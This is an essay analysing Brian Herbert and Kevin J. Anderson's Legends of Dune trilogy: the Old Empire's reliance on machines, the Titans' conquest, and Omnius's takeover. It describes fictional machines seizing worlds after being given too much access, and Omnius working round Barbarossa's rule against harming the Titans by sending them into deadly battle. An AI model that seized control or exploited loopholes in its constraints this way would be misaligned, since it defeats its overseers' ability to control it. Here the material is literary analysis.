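# How Brian Herbert's Legends of Dune depicts humanity ceding control to machines

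## The trilogy and the machine-dependent society where it begins

Legends of Dune is a trilogy of science fiction novels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson. Tor Books published *The Butlerian Jihad* in 2002, *The Machine Crusade* in 2003 and *The Battle of Corrin* in 2004. All three are prequels to *Dune* (1965), by Brian Herbert's father, Frank Herbert, in which the young nobleman Paul Atreides becomes the prophet of a desert planet and overthrows an emperor. The trilogy takes place more than ten thousand years earlier and is about the Butlerian Jihad, a war between humans and thinking machines, the books' name for computers and robots with artificial intelligence. Frank Herbert mentioned this war throughout his own series but never narrated it.

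When the first novel opens, machines have ruled most of humanity for a thousand years. In the backstory, the Old Empire, a human civilization spread across many planets, sinks into listlessness and leaves its work to machines. Twenty human rebels, who call themselves the Titans, turn those machines into an army and conquer most of the empire. The Titans who live long enough become cymeks, human brains in canisters that fit into a variety of machine bodies. A computer network called Omnius, or the evermind, then takes power from them. It rules the Synchronized Worlds, each of which has its own regularly updated copy of Omnius. The League of Nobles, an alliance of human planets, stays free of both the Titans and the network.

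### The authors and Frank Herbert's notes

Herbert and Anderson both contributed ideas to these books, and an outsider can't reliably tell whose are whose. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Brian Herbert* (2018), Herbert said that Anderson, who has a degree in physics, tends to draft the more scientific storylines in their Dune novels, while Herbert, who studied sociology, tends to draft the more philosophical ones. Each then rewrites the other's chapters. A passage about a whole civilization giving up on thought sounds like Herbert's work, but that is a guess, and Herbert said the two men's styles are similar.

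It was Herbert, however, who wanted to write about this period. He told AMC's Clayton Neuman in 2009 that when the collaboration began, Anderson wanted to write "Dune 7", the sequel Frank Herbert did not live to write, while he wanted to go back ten thousand years to the Jihad. Instead, they first published three prequels set in the decades before *Dune*. The theme may have been part of the attraction. When the Science Fiction Book Club asked what his father wanted readers to take from the series, Herbert named three big messages, including "beware of thinking machines".

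It is harder to tell how much of the story comes from Frank Herbert. Brian Herbert mentions more than 1,000 pages of his father's working notes, which he located in 1997, and a 600-page concordance to the original novels, which he compiled himself before writing anything. But the notes he describes most exactly, an outline of about thirty pages, are for Dune 7. In an essay on Barnes & Noble's *Dune* page for the first novel, the two authors wrote that the unpublished notes gave them "some important clues" to the events of the Jihad but "none of the extensive details". The publicity on Dune Novels' *The Butlerian Jihad* page, which describes them as "working from Frank Herbert's own notes", is accurate but could easily suggest that the notes contributed more.

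Some readers doubt even the smaller claim. The web essay *Dune notes* gathers fans' arguments that Brian Herbert and Anderson overstate the notes, along with a recollection by Willis McNelly, the editor of *The Dune Encyclopedia*. McNelly had proposed writing a Jihad prequel with Frank Herbert, who agreed to a general plot outline based on the encyclopedia's version of the war. Frank Herbert died before they could continue, and McNelly kept no written notes from him about it. This suggests that Frank Herbert had no fixed plan that ruled out other versions, though it doesn't prove that his son found nothing in the boxes. Brian Herbert and Anderson themselves list the Titans' general, Agamemnon, among the characters they created. It is safest to assume that they developed the trilogy's account of the Old Empire's fall themselves, from a few hints.

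### Who tells the backstory, and how long it lasts

Most of what a reader learns about the Old Empire comes from a prologue of under a thousand words. Its narrator is Princess Irulan, the daughter of the emperor whom Paul Atreides overthrows in *Dune*. She writes during the holy war that follows, to explain "what we fight against" by going back to its origins. The history itself begins after her opening address and a break. Its narrator is unnamed, though Irulan's promise to "tell the story" suggests that she is still speaking.

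Irulan is writing long after the events, and she mentions "the most ancient records" and "the very myths of Dune" without distinguishing between them. The Jihad took place between the Old Empire and her own time, and it left her civilization with a religious ban on machines that imitate the human mind. When she calls the old rulers foolish and their subjects barely alive, she is passing on the judgment of people who grew up under that ban. The judgment may be fair, but she gives little evidence for it.

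The Titans, who lived through the empire's last years and survive as cymeks eleven centuries later, fill in some of the gaps with recollections scattered through the novels. According to the Dune Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, Agamemnon was born Andrew Skouros on Earth and had a pampered upbringing in those last years. As a teenager he grew unhappy with a society that seemed stagnant, and he began studying the military victories of the distant past. His account is closer to the events than Irulan's but hardly more neutral, because a conqueror has every reason to remember the people he conquered as passive.

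The sequence of events is simple enough to set out in a table.

| Period | Length | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| Old Empire | Thousands of years | A human emperor and other human rulers |
| Time of Titans | About a century | The Titans, on most human planets |
| Rule of Omnius | About a thousand years | Omnius, on the Synchronized Worlds |
| Butlerian Jihad | Nearly a century | Humans and machines at war |

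Irulan's figures of a century for the Titans and a thousand years for Omnius are consistent with dates given elsewhere. Years marked "B.G." count backwards from the founding of the Spacing Guild, which later monopolized space travel. The Dune Wiki's *Old Empire/XD* page puts the Titans' conquest in 1287 B.G., and Frank Herbert's glossary entry, quoted in *Dune notes*, dates the Jihad from 201 to 108 B.G. That leaves 1,086 years for the Titans and Omnius together, close to the prologue's eleven hundred. The wiki's article on Agamemnon gives the Titans a "centuries-long" rule, which cannot be right if Omnius then ruled for a thousand years.

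### How the Old Empire came to depend on machines

Irulan describes the decline in one short paragraph. She begins with the result, that humanity "lost its drive" in the last days of the Old Empire, and then explains how it happened. Civilization had spread from Earth across the stars and then stagnated. "With few ambitions, most people allowed efficient machines to perform everyday tasks", she continues. She describes the deeper damage only after this, as people gradually "ceased to think, or dream", or to live in any full sense.

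A man from a distant star system arrives in this society, having taken the name Tlaloc from an ancient god of rain. He makes speeches to "languid crowds" to try to revive their spirit, but they seem only to listen. What Tlaloc wanted them to do is unclear, even to devoted readers. The wiki's articles on Agamemnon and the Titans describe his ideas as "reactionary", while its article on the Old Empire describes them as "progressive" and "reform-minded". He wins over only a few misfits, who start to meet in secret and plan to overthrow the government. They later succeed by reprogramming the empire's machines.

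As the prologue is worded, people lost their ambition before they came to rely on machines. People who already wanted little let machines take over their chores, and afterwards they lost the habit of thinking. Machines would then be a symptom of the decline at first and perhaps a cause of it later, with each step of reliance making the next one easier. But this feedback loop is a reader's inference. Irulan's word "gradually" gives an order in time, but she never explains how having one's chores done leads to an inability to think, or what caused the initial stagnation. The wiki's Old Empire page describes the empire's stagnation and its dependence on technology as growing together over the millennia.

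The two answers call for different remedies. If machines had dulled people's minds, taking the machines away might sharpen them again. A character in Frank Herbert's *Dune* describes the Jihad this way, as the removal of a crutch. If people had stopped wanting anything before they handed over the housework, they would need a reason to want something, with or without machines. Tlaloc's speeches fit the second diagnosis, since he appeals to the human spirit and, at least in the prologue, doesn't complain about the robots. His failure doesn't refute that diagnosis, because the crowds may have been too apathetic to respond, or he may have been a poor speaker.

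Agamemnon's youth is evidence against blaming machines alone for humanity's supposed loss of drive. He grew up in comfort in the same automated society as everyone else, and according to the Dune Wiki he spent countless hours on online strategy games, where he met Juno, his future lover and fellow conqueror. Technology and leisure did not dull their ambition, and the games may even have fed it. They were exceptions in a civilization of many worlds, but others also kept their drive. On the edges of the empire, whole groups of planets organized a defense, formed the League of Nobles and kept their freedom through many battles. When Irulan writes "humanity", she seems to mean the comfortable majority near the center.

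### Three kinds of reliance

The prologue also does not distinguish between machines doing chores, machines making decisions, and people becoming unable to do without machines. A kitchen robot that cooks the dinner its owner asked for is doing a chore. If it decides what the household eats, it has taken over a decision. If nobody in the house can cook any more, the household cannot do without the robot, whoever chooses the menu. These conditions often occur together, but they do not have to. Most houses in a cold country cannot do without a boiler, for example, even though it makes no decisions. "Delegation" covers both chores and decisions, as long as the person handing them over expects to keep authority over the machine.

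Irulan says that people left "everyday tasks" to machines, but there is surprisingly little evidence that they also left decisions to them. The Old Empire in the prologue still has human rulers, however foolish, and the rebels see those rulers as the obstacle. Irulan calls the machines of that time "servile". They have artificial intelligence but no ambition until one of the rebels gives it to them. The Dune Wiki does describe thinking machines that controlled an empire's daily operations, but this was the Titans' empire, after the conquest. On this reading, the citizens of the Old Empire had handed over their labor but kept, at least formally, the right to decide, though they had stopped using it much.

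The prologue doesn't directly answer the most important of these questions for what follows, which is whether people could have managed without the machines. Irulan calls the machines "ubiquitous", which tells us only that there were many of them. The wiki's article on Agamemnon calls society "utterly dependent" on its framework of artificial intelligence, but that is a fan's summary of the novels. In the prologue, nobody tries to switch the machines off, and no planet has to feed itself without them. People may have relied on the machines mostly out of habit and could have given them up, but if they truly depended on them, anyone who seized the machines would also control food and transport, and could rule without much fighting.

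The sources give few facts about the Old Empire that would help a reader choose between these possibilities. Irulan doesn't say who owned, built or repaired the machines, or whether any law limited what they could do. Nor does she say how people earned a living once the machines did the work, or whether they needed to. According to the wiki, "not much is known" about the empire's rules and administration. The wiki describes a weak emperor, whose descendants kept the empty title for centuries, and an army that was short of men but still highly competent. It also lists a few military ranks, such as Bashar and Burseg.

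Other details hint that the society was less inert than Irulan describes. The Titan Xerxes was a former prince who financed the rebellion, so hereditary rank still existed and money could still buy something. The rebels met in secret, presumably because they thought the authorities might stop them.

The publisher's summary on Hachette UK's page for *The Butlerian Jihad* (2012) omits the decline and begins with "ambitious men and women" who use powerful computers to seize the heart of the empire. This changes who is to blame, since the population's apathy plays no part. Irulan's version depends on that apathy, but she never dates it. Her "gradually" could mean a single generation or several thousand years, and a society that declines over thousands of years has many more chances to notice.

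## How twenty rebels used the machines to conquer the Old Empire

Tlaloc's speeches failed to rouse the crowds, and few citizens of the Old Empire would have taken the trouble to march, fight or keep order afterwards. The rebels therefore needed a way to win without the mass support that revolutions usually depend on. Machines were everywhere in the empire, so Agamemnon and Juno, a brilliant tactician, recruited a programmer who took the name Barbarossa, and he worked out how to use the machines to conquer it.

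### Barbarossa's reprogramming

Barbarossa formed his army by reprogramming machines that were already at work. In the prologue, which Barnes & Noble reprints, Irulan writes that he gave them "certain human characteristics, including the ambition to conquer". She doesn't list the other characteristics, but she calls the result "fearless aggressors". In a later chapter of Herbert and Anderson's *Historie Duny* (2024), the Czech edition of *The Butlerian Jihad*, a passage about the robot Erasmus adds that Barbarossa tinkered with the Old Empire's original intelligent computers and gave them goals and a semblance of personality.

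Giving the machines a desire to conquer probably mattered most. Barbarossa could have left them servile and ordered them to fight, but then twenty people would have had to direct every unit on every planet. A machine that wants to conquer can find its next target without being told. That may explain the odd choice to give the machines a goal that didn't specify who should rule afterwards, but this is a guess, because neither Irulan nor the later chapter gives Barbarossa's reasons. Barbarossa did take one precaution, a rule against directly harming the Titans.

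The novel's chapters open with quotations from invented books, including Barbarossa's *Anatomy of a Rebellion*. He compares the intelligent machine to an evil genie let out of its bottle. The quotation is undated, so he may be boasting about what he did to the empire or regretting what the machines later did to him. Another quotation, from Sister Becca the Finite, puts the fatal moment earlier, saying that humanity signed its own death warrant when it built a computer that could gather information and learn from it. Irulan's history only partly supports her. The Old Empire's machines stayed obedient until someone changed their goals, so the ability to learn was not enough to make them conquerors.

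Tlaloc's own views make the method stranger still. In the prologue he talks only about reviving the human spirit, but in a line from his book *A Time for Titans*, which readers have collected on Goodreads' *The Butlerian Jihad Quotes*, he writes, "Technology should have freed mankind from the burdens of life", and complains that it created new ones. He then led a revolt that could not have succeeded without technology. Perhaps he saw no contradiction, since the machines would now serve people with a purpose. Irulan doesn't mention any plan to give the languid crowds a purpose too.

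### Why twenty people were enough

Battle robots did most of the fighting, and Agamemnon and the other rebels had only to take control of what was left. Herbert and Anderson mention this in a scene set a thousand years later, when the six surviving Titans meet secretly on a barren planetoid to plot against Omnius. The machines will be on the other side in this new war, so the Titans will have to fight for themselves.

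Agamemnon has a more flattering explanation. In the opening battle of Herbert and Anderson's *Butlers Djihad* (2016), the German edition of the same novel, the narration follows his thoughts as he prepares to attack the League's capital, and it attributes the twenty rebels' defeat of an empire to his military skill and instinct for conquest. The two accounts are compatible, since robots still need a campaign plan. But there is good reason to discount Agamemnon's share, because in another passage on Goodreads his son Vorian, who grew up on his memoirs, realizes that his father distorted events, took credit and hid the extent of the suffering.

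The Titan Dante, a bureaucrat and accountant, may have been just as important. The narrator of the meeting scene says the Old Empire would never have fallen without his clever manipulation of clerical and administrative matters, but the scene doesn't describe what he manipulated. An empire of many planets depends on orders, appointments, shipments and records, so a man who could alter them might delay a garrison or get a programmer into the right building. He might also have worked out how to get Barbarossa's changes to machines on so many worlds, a problem Irulan ignores.

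The work of Dante and Barbarossa explains how so few people could win. A conqueror usually needs the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom can desert, refuse an order or demand a share of the spoils. Barbarossa's reprogrammed machines replaced the soldiers, and Dante could make the existing administration work for the rebels, perhaps without its officials noticing. The rebels therefore did not need the support of the population, which was too listless to join a rebellion and, for the same reason, unlikely to resist one.

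The Titans seem to have thought they won because their opponents were complacent. At the secret meeting, Juno asks whether Omnius has grown complacent, as the humans of the Old Empire had. The League of Nobles faced the same aggressive machines and drove them back, which is some evidence that she is right about the empire. Distance may have helped the League as much as determination, because the Titans' forces must have thinned out as they spread across the galaxy. Still, the machines could be resisted, and they conquered most of humanity partly because so few people organized a defense.

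### How the Titans came to depend on the machines

After their victory, the Titans divided the planets and peoples among themselves. Dante worked out the division, which Herbert and Anderson describe as fair enough for the Titans to rule smoothly for a hundred years. The Titans lived in luxurious villas, and Barbarossa's machines enforced their edicts.

"Smoothly" can only describe relations among the rulers. In one of the Goodreads passages, another character asks Vorian whether he knows about "the horrors during the Time of Titans" and the Hrethgir Rebellions, and dismisses what he has read as his father's propaganda. According to the Dune Wiki, the original Titans coined "hrethgir" as an insult for ordinary humans, whom they considered weak in body and mind. If the rebellions took place under the Titans, as the question suggests, the supposedly passive population did resist, and the Titans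 would have needed their machines to police it long after the conquest.

Tlaloc had vowed to subdue the League one day, but he died in an accident after less than a decade in power. Agamemnon took his place. His mentor's death reminded him that he was mortal, and he wanted to rule for centuries, so he and Juno chose the risky operation that made them the first cymeks, with their brains housed in canisters. Electrafluid in the canister keeps the brain alive and carries its signals to whatever body the canister is plugged into. A cymek can therefore move from a six-legged walker to a warship and feel each as its own body. Agamemnon experiences his ship's sensors as a thousand eyes and its engines as strong legs.

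The other Titans followed one at a time as they began to feel their age. According to the Dune Wiki, Xerxes was the last. The wiki compares them to the Cogitors, philosophers who also live on as brains in canisters but do without the senses so they can think in peace. The Titans, by contrast, wanted to go on ruling, and they built mechanical bodies and sensors to replace their human bodies and senses. Only Hecate renounced power, and she left for deep space before Omnius took over.

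The Titans couldn't survive without machines once surgeons had made them cymeks, whereas the Old Empire's citizens might have managed without their robots. A brain in a canister can't feed itself or move on its own, and according to the Dune Wiki, cymeks without their machine bodies were vulnerable to many kinds of manipulation.

But a canister and a set of metal legs are not artificial intelligence, and the novel shows that cymeks can live and fight without it. In the attack on the League's capital, Agamemnon shuts down every computer on his ship and lets it fall blindly through the planet's defensive field. On the way to their secret meeting, he and the other Titans navigate without computers, using their own human abilities.

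The Titans needed machines to govern the empire. The League's capital alone has hundreds of millions of inhabitants, and each Titan ruled various planets. No individual could collect taxes, settle disputes or watch for revolts among so many people. Irulan writes that the Titans used "increasingly sophisticated computers and robots to maintain order". According to the Dune Wiki, some relied on thinking machines more than others, and many spent their time on physical pleasures, usually violence or sex, while the machines ran the empire day to day.

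The Titans could have recruited human governors, judges and clerks, but that would have meant sharing power with people they despised, or at least giving those people a chance to conspire as the Titans themselves had. Because machines had spared them the need for followers during the war, they had none to help them govern in peacetime and still needed the machines. After overthrowing a society that left its chores to machines, they left the work of government to machines. Laziness explains part of this, certainly in the case of Xerxes, who would later surrender too much access to his network for the sake of more free time, but even an energetic Titan would have had too few people to govern without machines.

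### The League of Nobles and its slaves

The League shows that people in this universe could live without thinking machines. It has kept its freedom for about a thousand years when the first novel begins. Herbert and Anderson open the chapter about the Titans' secret meeting with a maxim that Rell Arkov delivered at the League's charter meeting. Arkov said people had learned one negative thing from computers: that setting guidelines is a job for humans, not machines.

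Arkov's maxim is a curious lesson for its time. According to Irulan, the League formed to fight the Titans, before Omnius existed. Assuming that Arkov spoke at its founding, the enemy's guidelines still came from humans. Twenty of them decided what happened on most inhabited planets, and machines carried out their orders. The maxim would not have condemned this arrangement, because Arkov addressed whether a human or a machine was in charge, not how many humans should have a voice. It might still have warned the Titans about where the arrangement was heading.

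The League does not reject all technology. Its capital, Salusa Secundus, has a network of sensors that warns of approaching ships, and its command center is full of automatic systems. Surgeons there replace both lungs of a wounded officer. Its most important defense is a set of shields that destroy the gel circuits of any artificial intelligence that passes through them. The shields work for the League partly because it has no thinking machines. A planet whose ships depended on gel circuits would cut itself off by turning on the shields.

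The League's use of slaves in place of complex machines comes up in the parliament on Salusa shortly before Agamemnon's attack. Serena Butler, the nineteen-year-old daughter of the League's viceroy, is making only her third speech there. She wants the League to protect the Unallied Planets, small human settlements that belong to neither side, and she points out that League members raid them for slaves. The delegate from the planet Poritrin, who knows that she means him, interrupts. In Herbert and Anderson's German edition, he replies that slavery is an accepted practice and that, without complex machines, the League has no other way to increase its workforce. He also says that Salusa itself has kept slaves from a people called the Zensunni for nearly two centuries.

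The translations differ on Serena's answer. In the German she promises that Salusa will end slavery, while in the Czech she says that it already has, and that this took ingenuity and a willingness to change. If Salusa has freed its slaves and remains the League's rich and well-defended capital, a planet can do without both thinking machines and slavery, and the delegate is wrong. If Salusa still keeps slaves, Serena is arguing from principle without an example to support her.

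Even without Salusa, the argument is weak. The delegate assumes that the workforce has to grow and that nobody would do the work for pay. He is right that without machines, someone must do the work or everyone must live with less, but the workers don't have to be captives. The delegates listening to him have comfortable villas and estates, and others bring them refreshments in the chamber. They could give up some of this comfort. When Serena proposes sending envoys to the Unallied Planets to form alliances, one delegate asks who will pay.

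The synchronized worlds offer better evidence against the delegate. Omnius has all the complex machines it could want but still keeps human slaves. At the secret meeting, Dante asks why the network bothers, when ordinary robots with minimal intelligence could do the same work with less trouble. Barbarossa answers that Omnius regards humans as a resource and doesn't like waste. Slavery exists both where machines are plentiful and where people reject them, and in both places the slaves have no power to refuse, so a shortage of machines can't be the whole explanation.

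Thinking machines do help to preserve slavery in the League, though not in the way the delegate claims. Serena's father, Manion Butler, had warned her in private that only a common enemy holds the League together, and that she should never attack the nobles' way of life. When the exchange grows heated, he reminds the chamber that each planet sets its own laws, customs and technology, and argues that the machines are a terrible enough enemy without a civil war among humans. His caution is reasonable, since a divided League might well fall, but it means that the slaves must wait until the danger ends, and it has already lasted a thousand years. Serena is still arguing for her alliances when sirens sound and a voice announces that the thinking machines have entered the system.

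## How Omnius took power from the Titans

The Titans had ruled for about a century when they lost their empire to the machines that ran it. Irulan recounts this in four sentences of the prologue, which Barnes & Noble reprints. The Titan Xerxes wanted more free time to enjoy himself, so he gave his artificial intelligence network too much access. The network seized control of a whole planet and soon of others. It named itself Omnius and conquered every world the Titans ruled before they could warn one another.

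BreezeWiki, a mirror of the fan-run Dune Wiki, adds that the planet was Ix and the year 1182 B.G. That is 105 years after the Titans' conquest.

### What Xerxes gave away

Irulan doesn't say what Xerxes gave the network access to. It already handled much of the daily work of government, so he may have added the weapons, the links to other planets, or simply permission to act without asking him. The translators had to choose an interpretation. In the Czech edition, Xerxes hands over excessive access rights, like those on a computer account, while the German edition uses *Befugnisse*, the powers that an official holds. The Czech wording suggests a security lapse that stricter permissions might have prevented, whereas the German suggests that Xerxes delegated decisions to a network he still expected to obey him.

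It is even less clear how the network became sentient, or when. Irulan calls it "pervasive" before Xerxes's mistake and "sentient" in the next sentence. It may have become conscious only after the mistake, or it may have been conscious for years and waiting for a chance. A Fandom article about the Titans says the extra autonomy allowed Omnius to come into being. In the chapter that introduces the robot Erasmus, however, Herbert and Anderson seem to describe a slower process, in which the machines that Barbarossa had reprogrammed evolved by themselves into one great electronic mind. A later chapter calls that mind newborn at the time of Xerxes's mistake, which favors a sudden awakening.

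The Titans had decades to notice Omnius's mind if it developed gradually, but if it appeared in a day, they could have watched their machines closely and still seen nothing wrong. The takeover may not have required sentience, though, since a network with the goal of conquest and the means to achieve it could have seized Ix whether or not it was conscious.

The speed of Omnius's spread is easier to explain. Herbert and Anderson write that the limits of circuits and signal speed keep any single evermind to one planet, so Omnius must have spread from Ix across the empire by copying itself onto the computers of each new world. Irulan's comparison with a "virulent infestation" fits this well. The publisher's summary on Hachette UK leaves out both the spread and Xerxes. In it, the planetary computers, "each known as Omnius", seize control from their overlords.

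The Titans had no quick way to warn other planets. In the first novel, a scout's signal takes hours to cross a single solar system, and the voyage home from a battle takes weeks. A warning would have had to go by ship or over the machines' own network. If thinking machines flew the ships and carried the messages, Omnius could have stopped any warning from leaving a planet. Irulan doesn't say this happened, but it would explain how every Titan was caught off guard.

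### Was it Xerxes's fault?

Irulan mainly blames one man's laziness for the Titans' loss of their empire, but it also depended on several other conditions. Barbarossa had given the machines the ambition to conquer, and Omnius, the mind they became, kept some of it. Omnius could take over the computers of one planet after another in the same way, and the rulers of those planets could not warn each other in time. If Omnius had been unable to spread, the Titans would have lost only Ix and could have tried to take it back. With a few days' warning, some of them might have shut down their own networks.

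Barbarossa had made the machines ambitious, which is probably why Xerxes's mistake lost the Titans their whole empire and not just one planet. The Old Empire offers a rough comparison. Its machines were everywhere, and they stayed servile until Barbarossa changed them. But ambition was not the only difference, because the Old Empire also seems to have kept its government in human hands, and its computers were simpler than those the Titans later used. A servile network with too much access could still have done great harm by carrying out a careless order across a whole planet, or by obeying an intruder, as the Old Empire's machines obeyed Barbarossa. But it would have had no reason of its own to take a second planet.

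Ambition alone did not bring the Titans down either, since machines that wanted to conquer had served them for a century without taking over, perhaps because nobody had yet given them enough access. This arrangement was fragile because it relied on every Titan always being careful. Tlaloc was dead and Hecate had left, so at most eighteen remained. Suppose each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of making a mistake like Xerxes's. The chance that at least one would do so within a century is 1 − 0.999^1800, or about 83 percent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but even a much smaller risk would add up over the many centuries the Titans intended to rule.

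The other Titans blame Xerxes anyway. Herbert and Anderson describe him as the lowest of the group, guilty of an unforgivable error and obsessed for centuries with redeeming himself. Agamemnon exploits this obsession by ordering him to go in first in the attack on the League's capital. According to BreezeWiki, Agamemnon cheers when Xerxes dies. Barbarossa, who gave the machines their ambition, remains Agamemnon's closest friend.

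Xerxes deserves some of the blame, because he risked the Titans' shared empire to get more free time. But he did not design the machines, and he was not the only Titan who left the work of ruling to them. Agamemnon's plans suggest he knows the problem went beyond Xerxes. He wants to switch the computers off and rule with the help of neo-cymeks, people whom Omnius later rewarded by putting their brains into machines. If Xerxes had been the only problem, Agamemnon could have restored the old system under more careful management.

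### How Omnius rules

Omnius governs the Synchronized Worlds through near-identical copies of itself, one on each planet. Fifteen update ships carry the current version between them on fixed routes. One of these ships, the *Dream Voyager*, has a robot captain, Seurat, and a human copilot, Agamemnon's son Vorian. Omnius watches through screens in every building and small flying cameras called watcheyes. One watcheye follows Erasmus around his villa on the planet Corrin, and the narrator wonders whether this shows deep curiosity or a strangely human paranoia.

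Omnius began with an urge to conquer but has become surprisingly passive. The League has not faced a major attack for almost a hundred years, and Erasmus remarks that Agamemnon has complained for centuries about Omnius's lack of ambition. Omnius kept only part of its original ambition, and perhaps a dislike of waste and risk now outweighs what remains. It seems mainly to want order, rather than the glory the Titans sought through conquest.

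The copies make Omnius hard to destroy, since losing one planet leaves all the others running. But their knowledge differs between updates, and anything a copy hasn't shared can be lost when it is destroyed. In 203 B.G., according to BreezeWiki, the Omnius on Giedi Prime sent probes into uncharted space to found new machine colonies, and no other copy ever learned of it. The Omnius on Earth made a bet with Erasmus about whether trusted humans would stay loyal, and Erasmus set out to win by turning some of them against the machines. Slaves on Earth then revolted, the League destroyed that copy, and Vorian, who had changed sides, captured its last update. The Omnius on Corrin never found out about the bet because Erasmus, the only machine that still knew, kept quiet despite the watcheyes.

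The update ships proved to be a weakness. The first chapter of *Die Schlacht von Corrin*, the German edition of the third novel, recounts how Vorian put a computer virus into the updates that Seurat was carrying. Seurat unknowingly delivered it to one copy of Omnius after another. Omnius had conquered the Titans' planets by spreading from computer to computer, and Vorian attacked it in much the same way. Near the end of the war, when three versions of Omnius were stranded together on Corrin, the main one still feared infection and was reluctant to accept updates from the others. The other two joined forces and defeated it.

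### Barbarossa's restriction

The Titans survived the takeover because of Barbarossa. When he reprogrammed the Old Empire's machines, he included a restriction deep in their code that prevented them from directly harming a Titan. Omnius inherited this restriction and could not kill its former masters.

Barbarossa's rule protected the Titans' lives but not their power, perhaps because he assumed that they would always be the ones giving orders. Omnius took their planets, gave them orders and kept them under watch without breaking it. Fandom describes the Titans in this period as "harmless celebrities" who commissioned grand statues and buildings in memory of their better days. Agamemnon still leads armies, but only where Omnius sends him. During the attack on the League's capital, he remembers that the watcheyes are recording and adds that the cymeks will sterilize the planet for the glory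 of Omnius.

Even the rule protecting the Titans' lives depends on the word "directly". Shortly before the attack, Barbarossa defeats one of Omnius's fighting machines in a gladiatorial arena. A robot fighting a Titan would seem to be trying to harm him, and Herbert and Anderson don't explain why the rule permits it. Damage to a cymek's replaceable body may not count as harm as long as the brain canister is safe, or the robot may have to avoid a killing blow.

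As his prize, Barbarossa asks for permission to attack the League. Omnius grants it and explains why to Erasmus over dinner. Barbarossa was entertaining, Omnius says, and one of the Titans could be killed, which might not be a bad thing. Erasmus understands at once, since their programming doesn't allow them to harm their creators directly. "Accidents happen", Omnius replies (translated literally from the Czech). BreezeWiki's statement that Omnius never showed any will to get rid of the Titans can't be right.

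Omnius has not broken the rule. The Titans asked for the attack, and any shots that kill them will come from human soldiers. Omnius also has a good military reason to send cymeks, since they can pass through the League's shields and robots can't, so the battle plan alone would not look suspicious.

Barbarossa could have closed this gap by forbidding the machines to put a Titan in danger, but then they could not have followed Agamemnon into any battle and might have refused to let him fly a ship. All six remaining Titans escape the attack. The defenders destroy at least six of the twenty-eight cymeks before the rest fire their brain canisters into space in escape pods.

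The rule protects only the twenty rebels. During the same dinner, a cook drops a carving knife, which scratches Erasmus's leg. Omnius asks whether Erasmus is going to kill this one, and Erasmus stabs the cook through the heart, partly to illustrate a remark about taking humans by surprise. Nothing in either machine's programming prevents it. Erasmus uses "our creators" to mean the Titans, not the species that built the first computers. According to BreezeWiki, Omnius exterminates Earth's entire slave population after the revolt there.

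Barbarossa's restriction kept the machines from attacking him and his friends, but it did not protect anyone else. He could hardly have extended it to all humans, because the rebellion would have failed if the machines could not attack the Old Empire's soldiers.

### The secret meeting

After the failed attack, the six Titans slip away from the fleet to plot against Omnius. They gain a little time by taking a dangerous route that the robot ships avoid. They land on a rock so close to a red dwarf that the star's radiation and magnetic fields will hide them from any probe.

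Xerxes is nervous from the start. He asks why Omnius doesn't get rid of them if it suspects them. Agamemnon answers that the restriction forbids it and that Xerxes's brain canister must be drying out. Xerxes says it still seems strange that something as powerful as Omnius can't get around whatever Barbarossa put into it. Barbarossa assures him that it hasn't and never will, because he knew what he was doing. He adds that Omnius never wastes resources, including the Titans.

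If Omnius has kept the Titans alive because they are useful, their survival for a thousand years doesn't prove that the restriction works. The restriction may never have been tested. Xerxes has asked a good question, but the others are too used to despising him to take it seriously.

At the dinner on Corrin, Erasmus spoke of the restriction as binding, so Barbarossa is right that it still works. But he is wrong to think that Omnius values the Titans too much to want them dead, because Omnius has just sent them into battle hoping that some of them would not come back. Nobody at the meeting considers this. Ajax, the most violent of the six, credits Barbarossa's victory in the arena for the permission to attack. The Titans also don't mention what happened to the twelve others, not counting Tlaloc and Hecate, who have disappeared from the group over the centuries.

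The Titans have only vague plans against Omnius. Dante has looked for weaknesses in Omnius and found none. Xerxes suggests searching for Hecate, the only Titan whom Omnius never controlled, but Agamemnon doesn't trust her. He would rather use Vorian, who has access to the central complex of the Omnius on Earth. Juno reminds him that he had similar hopes for his twelve previous sons and killed every one of them. They agree to destroy the League first and deal with Omnius afterwards. This suits Omnius, because a Titan might have a fatal accident in the additional battles.

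### How the Titans broke away

Only four Titans remain when the second novel, *The Machine Crusade* (2003), begins more than two decades after the first, according to the publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's page for the book. Ajax and Barbarossa are gone, and the others still take orders from Omnius. In 177 B.G., according to BreezeWiki, Omnius sends Xerxes to put down a rebellion on Ix, the planet Xerxes had lost a thousand years before.

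Decades of fighting the League have weakened Omnius, and the Titans see their chance to turn on it. They had planned to defeat the humans first, but the humans have helped them instead. A Goodreads reviewer quotes a speech from the novel: "The Army of the Jihad has worn down the thinking machines for us." With a group of neo-cymeks, the Titans seize the planet Bela Tegeuse and later Richese, and they fight on as a third side in the war.

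The restriction helped make this revolt possible. Because Omnius could not execute the Titans and kept using them as commanders, they were alive, armed and experienced when Omnius was weakest. It could have kept them away from ships and weapons without breaking the rule, but it evidently found them too useful.

The restriction seems to hold to the end. Fandom states that Omnius was unable to kill the Titans, and neither its history of the war nor BreezeWiki's describes Omnius killing one, even after they rebel. Xerxes dies before the third novel begins, which leaves Agamemnon, Juno and Dante. They no longer rely on thinking machines to rule, and OverDrive's description of the third novel has them "creating new lieutenants to do their will". One of these is Quentin Butler, a League officer whom they capture and forcibly turn into a cymek. His brain is still human, so no programming protects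 the Titans from him. Vorian pretends to return to his father's side, wins back Agamemnon's trust, and kills all three with Quentin's help.

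## The story as a warning about AI, and the objections to it

Frank Herbert explained the Jihad in two sentences of *Dune*, and he blamed people. Gaius Helen Mohiam, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit sisterhood, tells the young Paul Atreides that men once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free. "But that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them", she adds. People still quote the line in arguments about AI. Duncan (2026) opens the essay *Who Owns the Machines?* with it and argues that a handful of companies controlling AI is a more serious worry than a rogue superintelligence.

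Mohiam doesn't mention anything like Omnius. Some readers have concluded that Brian Herbert and Anderson changed the meaning of the war when they gave it a machine tyrant.

### Frank Herbert's version of the Jihad

In *Dune notes*, Gwern Branwen argues that Frank Herbert's Jihad was not a war against robots trying to exterminate humanity. The evidence is mostly the wording of the original novels. Mohiam says that men "turned their thinking over" to machines, so nobody forced them. Another passage recalls that an artificial intelligence once "guided" people, a word too mild for Omnius's treatment of its slaves. The war also left behind the principle "Man may not be replaced". Branwen thinks this would be an odd lesson to draw from a murderous computer, since a ban on autonomous machines would have been enough to prevent another one.

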